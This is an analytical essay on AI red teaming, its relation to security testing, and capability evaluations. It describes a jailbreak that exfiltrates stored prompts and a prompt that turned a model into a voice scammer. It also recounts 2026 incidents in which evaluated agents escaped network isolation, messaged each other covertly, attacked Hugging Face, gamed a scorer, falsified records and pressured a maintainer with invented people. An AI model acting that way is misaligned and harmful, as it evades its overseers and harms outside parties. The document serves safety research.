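Several researchers have argued that the separation from security harmed AI red teaming. Feffer and colleagues complain mainly about vagueness. A US executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". It did not specify which flaws testers should look for, who should test, with what resources, or what should happen to the results. The organisers of only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found.

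"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" warns that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. It proposes a list of questions to settle before, during and after a test, including which version of the model the testers are attacking, what threat they represent, whether their resources match a real adversary's and who will see the report. A security red team would normally agree on most of this before it started.

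Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers focus too much on the model and too little on everything around it. They propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea, when someone should ask whether the problem needs AI at all, to retirement, when old training data may remain in backups. They want AI testers to use ATT&CK and other established security practices, but also to correct what they see as the security field's mistake of making red teaming purely adversarial. Military red teaming had also included questioning a plan's assumptions.

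Sinha and colleagues make the most direct case for joining AI red teaming with cyber red teaming. They compare the test stages reported in 99 papers from the first field and 69 from the second.

| Stage | 99 AI papers | 69 cyber papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on scope and rules beforehand | None | Some |
| Scanning the system | None | Some |
| Analysing its vulnerabilities | None | Some |
| Exploiting ordinary software | None | Some |
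| Exploiting an AI component | All | None |

The last row is the most striking but probably the least informative, because reviewers who collect papers on AI red teaming will naturally find attacks on AI in them. The absence of any agreement on scope is more informative, since a test of a chatbot needs a scope as much as a test of a network does. But the counts cover only what papers report, and a researcher with a new jailbreak has little reason to describe the paperwork. Practice can be broader than the literature. About three-quarters of the products Microsoft tested were more than bare models, and its operations included reconnaissance and attacks on ordinary software.

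Shared channels for reporting flaws may be the most useful thing AI testers could borrow from ordinary security, where a coordinator such as CERT/CC tries to notify every company affected by a flaw. Sinha and colleagues cite a method for extracting training data from language models. Its discoverers told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

Sinha and colleagues also answer the objection that models can't be patched. Security teams already live with a few problems they can't fully patch, including Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. They block particular attacks where they can and add other layers of defence. For AI, Sinha and colleagues suggest following security registers, which have one kind of entry for a class of weakness and another for each specific case. CERT/CC's 2020 note on gradient descent would have fitted the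 first kind.

The critiques are not fully independent, because Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari worked on both of the papers from Carnegie Mellon University. Sinha is at the university's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC and contributed to the original threat matrix. The institute therefore has first-hand knowledge of both fields, but also a professional interest in the conclusion that AI testing belongs to cybersecurity.

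### The case against a merger

Others, as Sinha and colleagues describe them, think that AI systems differ in kind from other software and that adopting security's ready-made structure could hold testers back while the technology is changing quickly. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and separate bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) with their own rules. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, the panellist Gavin Klondike calls AI red teaming "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it also covers safety, ethics and the system's behaviour.

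The sides are less distinct than this suggests. Majumdar and colleagues want more security practice in AI testing, and they also recommend reporting centres for AI flaws. But they concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well, because AI systems behave probabilistically and their effects depend on the people around them.

Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or in the software, and will take the easiest way in. Their argument is convincing wherever there is an attacker. For example, a team that looked only at the model's replies, or only at the servers, could have missed the route Microsoft's testers took from a prompt to users' private data.

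The reply doesn't work for harm without an attacker. When a chatbot gives a distressed person bad advice, nobody has attacked it or looked for an easy way in. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that traditional red teams mainly consider harm to organisations, and recommend bringing in psychologists and other specialists when a test covers harm to people. Specialists can judge the advice, but a team following a security procedure would still begin by asking who the adversary is. Security's formats had already suited AI poorly before 2022, as in CERT/CC's note and the threat matrix's entry on GPT-2.

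Microsoft has in effect chosen a compromise, in which one team uses security's categories for some harms and its own for others. One of Bryan's examples shows the advantage. A tester jailbroke a language model and got it to recall recent prompts from its memory. In separate messages, he then had it store them under a short name, write code to send them to an outside server, and run the code. The tester used a jailbreak, a technique from harmful-content testing, to carry out an ordinary data theft.

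## What tests of weaknesses leave unknown about capabilities

The tester in Bryan's example could confirm the data theft by checking whether the data had arrived at the outside server. A tester who jailbreaks a chatbot and gets instructions for making a weapon has no quick way like this to check whether the instructions work.

### One failure rate, two models

In an invented example, a red team tries to jailbreak two language models, A and B, and each model's safeguards fail in 20 per cent of attempts. Other testers then switch the safeguards off and ask novices to carry out a difficult task, some with a model and some without.

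| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the safeguards fail | 20% | 20% |
| Novices who succeed without the model | 25% | 25% |
| Novices who succeed with the model | 26% | 60% |
| Uplift | 1 percentage point | 35 percentage points |

The red team's headline figure is the same for both models, although B is far more dangerous. The number of people a model helps depends on both measurements:

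extra successes = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × uplift.

If 1,000 novices each attempt one jailbreak, 200 get through, and the model adds 2 successes if it is A and 70 if it is B. If each novice makes ten independent attempts, 89 per cent get through at least once, and the model adds about 9 successes if it is A and 312 if it is B. Halving the failure rate to 10 per cent per attempt would then reduce B's figure only to about 228, because 65 per cent of the novices would still get through. The formula assumes that one successful jailbreak is enough for the whole task, which is doubtful for work that takes weeks.

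A safeguard failure rate of 20 per cent is compatible with any uplift, including a negative one if the model's advice is wrong. An uplift figure measured without safeguards also can't show how many people would get past them. A developer needs both figures to decide whether to release a model.

A model can also do well in an attack test because it lacks a skill the attack requires. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text. It can't follow harmful instructions written in base64, so Microsoft's testers would skip that attack. They also found that the larger models in the Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions, which may make them easier to jailbreak. Choosing attacks this way saves time, but testers first have to find out what the model can do.

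One reason to prefer attack tests is their lower cost. Testers would need about 30 novices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting B's uplift at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 30,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting A's.

### Microsoft's automated scammer

Of Microsoft's published exercises, the one about scams is the hardest to classify. The red team wanted to know whether a state-of-the-art language model could persuade people to take risks, which is a question about capability. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a prompt that told the model that no user would be harmed, after which it accepted the aim of the scam. The prompt also explained some persuasion techniques. The testers then added text-to-speech and speech-to-text software so that a person could talk to the automated scammer.

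The working demonstration proved that someone could assemble such a system from available parts, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report no measured effect on victims. They list the impact as a user falling victim to a scam, which the system might cause, and the weakness as insufficient safety training. The finding is therefore mainly about a safeguard, since a model with better safety training would have refused.

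A capability evaluation would need to test the automated caller on people. Researchers could recruit volunteers for a study of persuasion, randomly assign them to the automated caller or a human caller, and count how many agree to hand over play money. They would also have to run the model without the list of persuasion techniques, because some of its success might come from the testers' prompt. A low success rate wouldn't show that the program is harmless, because one that persuades one person in 1,000 could still be profitable if it can make a million cheap calls.

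The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has developed a way to measure how much text-based models can help in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

### Novices in a laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, including tests on troubleshooting experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help people with almost no laboratory experience.

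In one study, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use the internet but not language models, and the other could use both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in up to 39 sessions of four hours, on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

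The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

The groups differed by only one person, so the result shows neither that the models did harm nor that they made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the invented example's ratios of 1.04 for model A and 2.4 for model B. The trial's main result therefore can't distinguish a nearly useless model from one that more than doubles the success rate. The comparison is this imprecise because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, and the specialists and forecasters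 they surveyed expected 12 and 27 per cent.

The group with models did slightly better on the other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because the planned ones had very little statistical power, so it deserves less weight than a planned one would.

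Records of how people used the models help explain the gap between written tests and laboratory work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. A red team could have jailbroken every one of these models without finding out how they worked for novices in the laboratory.

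Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using language models, and more skilled users might get more out of them. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a novice working alone would first have to find or build.

### Simulated break-ins

Tests of hacking are quicker because a program can check whether an attack has worked. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a format borrowed from hacking contests, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved expert-level challenges 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete them before April 2025.

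AISI also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

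The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI doesn't claim that the model could break into a well-defended company. But the test may understate what the model can do, because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The model also worked alone, so the test can't show how much it would help a skilled criminal.

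For some capability tests, AISI asks developers to let it run their models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. A team testing safeguards would leave the classifiers on. The two teams could get very different success rates on the same model, and both results could be accurate. AISI does both kinds of testing, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

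### When the model under test attacks

In July 2026, a capability evaluation at OpenAI turned into a real attack. The company had disabled some safeguards to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws at full capability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, running as agents, acted without human direction when they got around the controls that separated them from the internet and then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

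*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, with help from the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

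The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have been impossible, and OpenAI found that they made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' scheme, the actor is a person whom the testers play, whereas in the Hugging Face incident it was the system under test. OpenAI has since added this possibility to its plans. *Path to Astra*, which covers its later model Astra, names two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself acting without authorisation.

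The incident also exposed problems with the capability evaluation. OpenAI had given each agent its own task, but METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Scores for single agents would have missed this. Scores could also have been too high, because the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without exploiting the flaws. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag. Checking for a flag is as fast and objective as Counterfit's check for a changed label, but a correct flag doesn't prove that the model has the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI reports that it has found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

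A model may also be able to do things it rarely does. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise the surrounding computers during the same evaluation. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If the company's own figure is roughly right, the July attack is good evidence of what the agents were able to do, but not of how often a released product would do it.

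The numbers in METR's account are approximate. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential information, though METR says it either kept or openly noted everything important to its conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

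A similar incident occurred at AISI in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking test in which seven models had open internet access and the developers' classifiers were switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

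Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran 35 times. Turning these counts into rates of 21 and 3 per cent would be risky, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. The instructions may also have contributed. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. But AISI says that it hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid using the open internet in this way, and that in some runs an error made the task look impossible to complete legitimately.

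AISI has since studied this behaviour in simulations, where an attack can't reach anyone. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models. AISI limits this finding to simulations.

Ordinary security testing would have helped in both cases. A red team could have attacked the test environment before anyone put a capable model inside it, as Microsoft's hackers attacked Azure. Neither the agents' scores nor a count of jailbreaks would have revealed a weak point in the environment. OpenAI now recommends that organisations use AI agents as red teams to check continually that their controls still work.

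### Did the security tradition limit frontier testing?

The security tradition could have delayed capability evaluation, or it could have narrowed what testers looked for. There is better evidence for the second.

Early security work on machine learning was narrow in scope. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's team at first focused mainly on traditional security flaws and evasion attacks. Microsoft's survey of 28 organisations left out failures without an attacker, and the threat matrix treated the copying of GPT-2 as theft but did not cover what the copy could do. Shevlane and colleagues proposed evaluations for dangerous capabilities in 2023, but in 2025 Microsoft's team still listed how to test for persuasion, deception and self-replication as an open question.

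Staffing probably reinforced this. A hacker can tell whether an attack has extracted a file from a server, but usually not whether a laboratory procedure would work. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that in several operations they needed outside specialists to judge content they couldn't assess themselves. Before 2022 the team consisted largely of hackers and specialists in adversarial machine learning, and such a team tends to choose questions it can answer.

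The criteria for success also favoured questions about weaknesses. An evasion attack succeeds when the label changes, and a jailbreak succeeds when the model complies. In the scam exercise, the testers had a result as soon as the system worked, so they could report it without measuring whether the system would deceive anyone.

However, red teams with a wider scope might have found little before 2022. AISI wrote in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. The classifiers that most companies ran in 2020, such as spam filters, couldn't attempt such tasks at all, so a red team would have wasted its time measuring whether they could help a criminal.

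This defence is weaker for language models. GPT-2 could write passable text in 2019, and OpenAI was already worried about fake news and spam, so there was a capability to measure. Even a result near zero would have been a useful baseline. AISI can show how fast models' hacking skills have grown only because it has results for models going back to November 2022.

The other objection is that the security teams didn't stop anyone else from testing capabilities. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues published their proposal and AISI began tracking hacking capabilities. The people and methods described in the founding documents of language-model testing had little in common with the security teams, although a check of the documents' citations might reveal some influence. The wider security profession also helped by supplying the capture-the-flag format that evaluators now use to test hacking capabilities.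 It is hard to argue that the security teams held back a field that developed largely without them.

The red-team tradition may still have limited capability testing inside particular companies. Managers who had an "AI red team" may have assumed that someone was already studying a model's dangers, and so not paid for a capability evaluation. Internal records from 2018 to 2023 could settle this. If a company turned down a proposed capability test because its red team had already approved the model, that would be direct evidence that the tradition limited testing. A refusal because the model was too weak to be dangerous would support the opposite view.

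Comparing companies would help less. One could check whether Microsoft and Facebook, which had security red teams for AI before 2022, began capability evaluations later than developers without such teams. But the companies also differed in how capable their models were and how much they worried about misuse, and either difference could explain a delay.

Researchers could test part of the argument now by running GPT-2 and other early language models through current capability evaluations, including trials with people. If the old models gave people no measurable help with anything harmful, earlier evaluations would have found little, regardless of the security teams' habits. If the models made a spammer noticeably more effective, an evaluation in 2019 could have detected the effect, and the companies' records would be worth searching for the reason nobody measured it.
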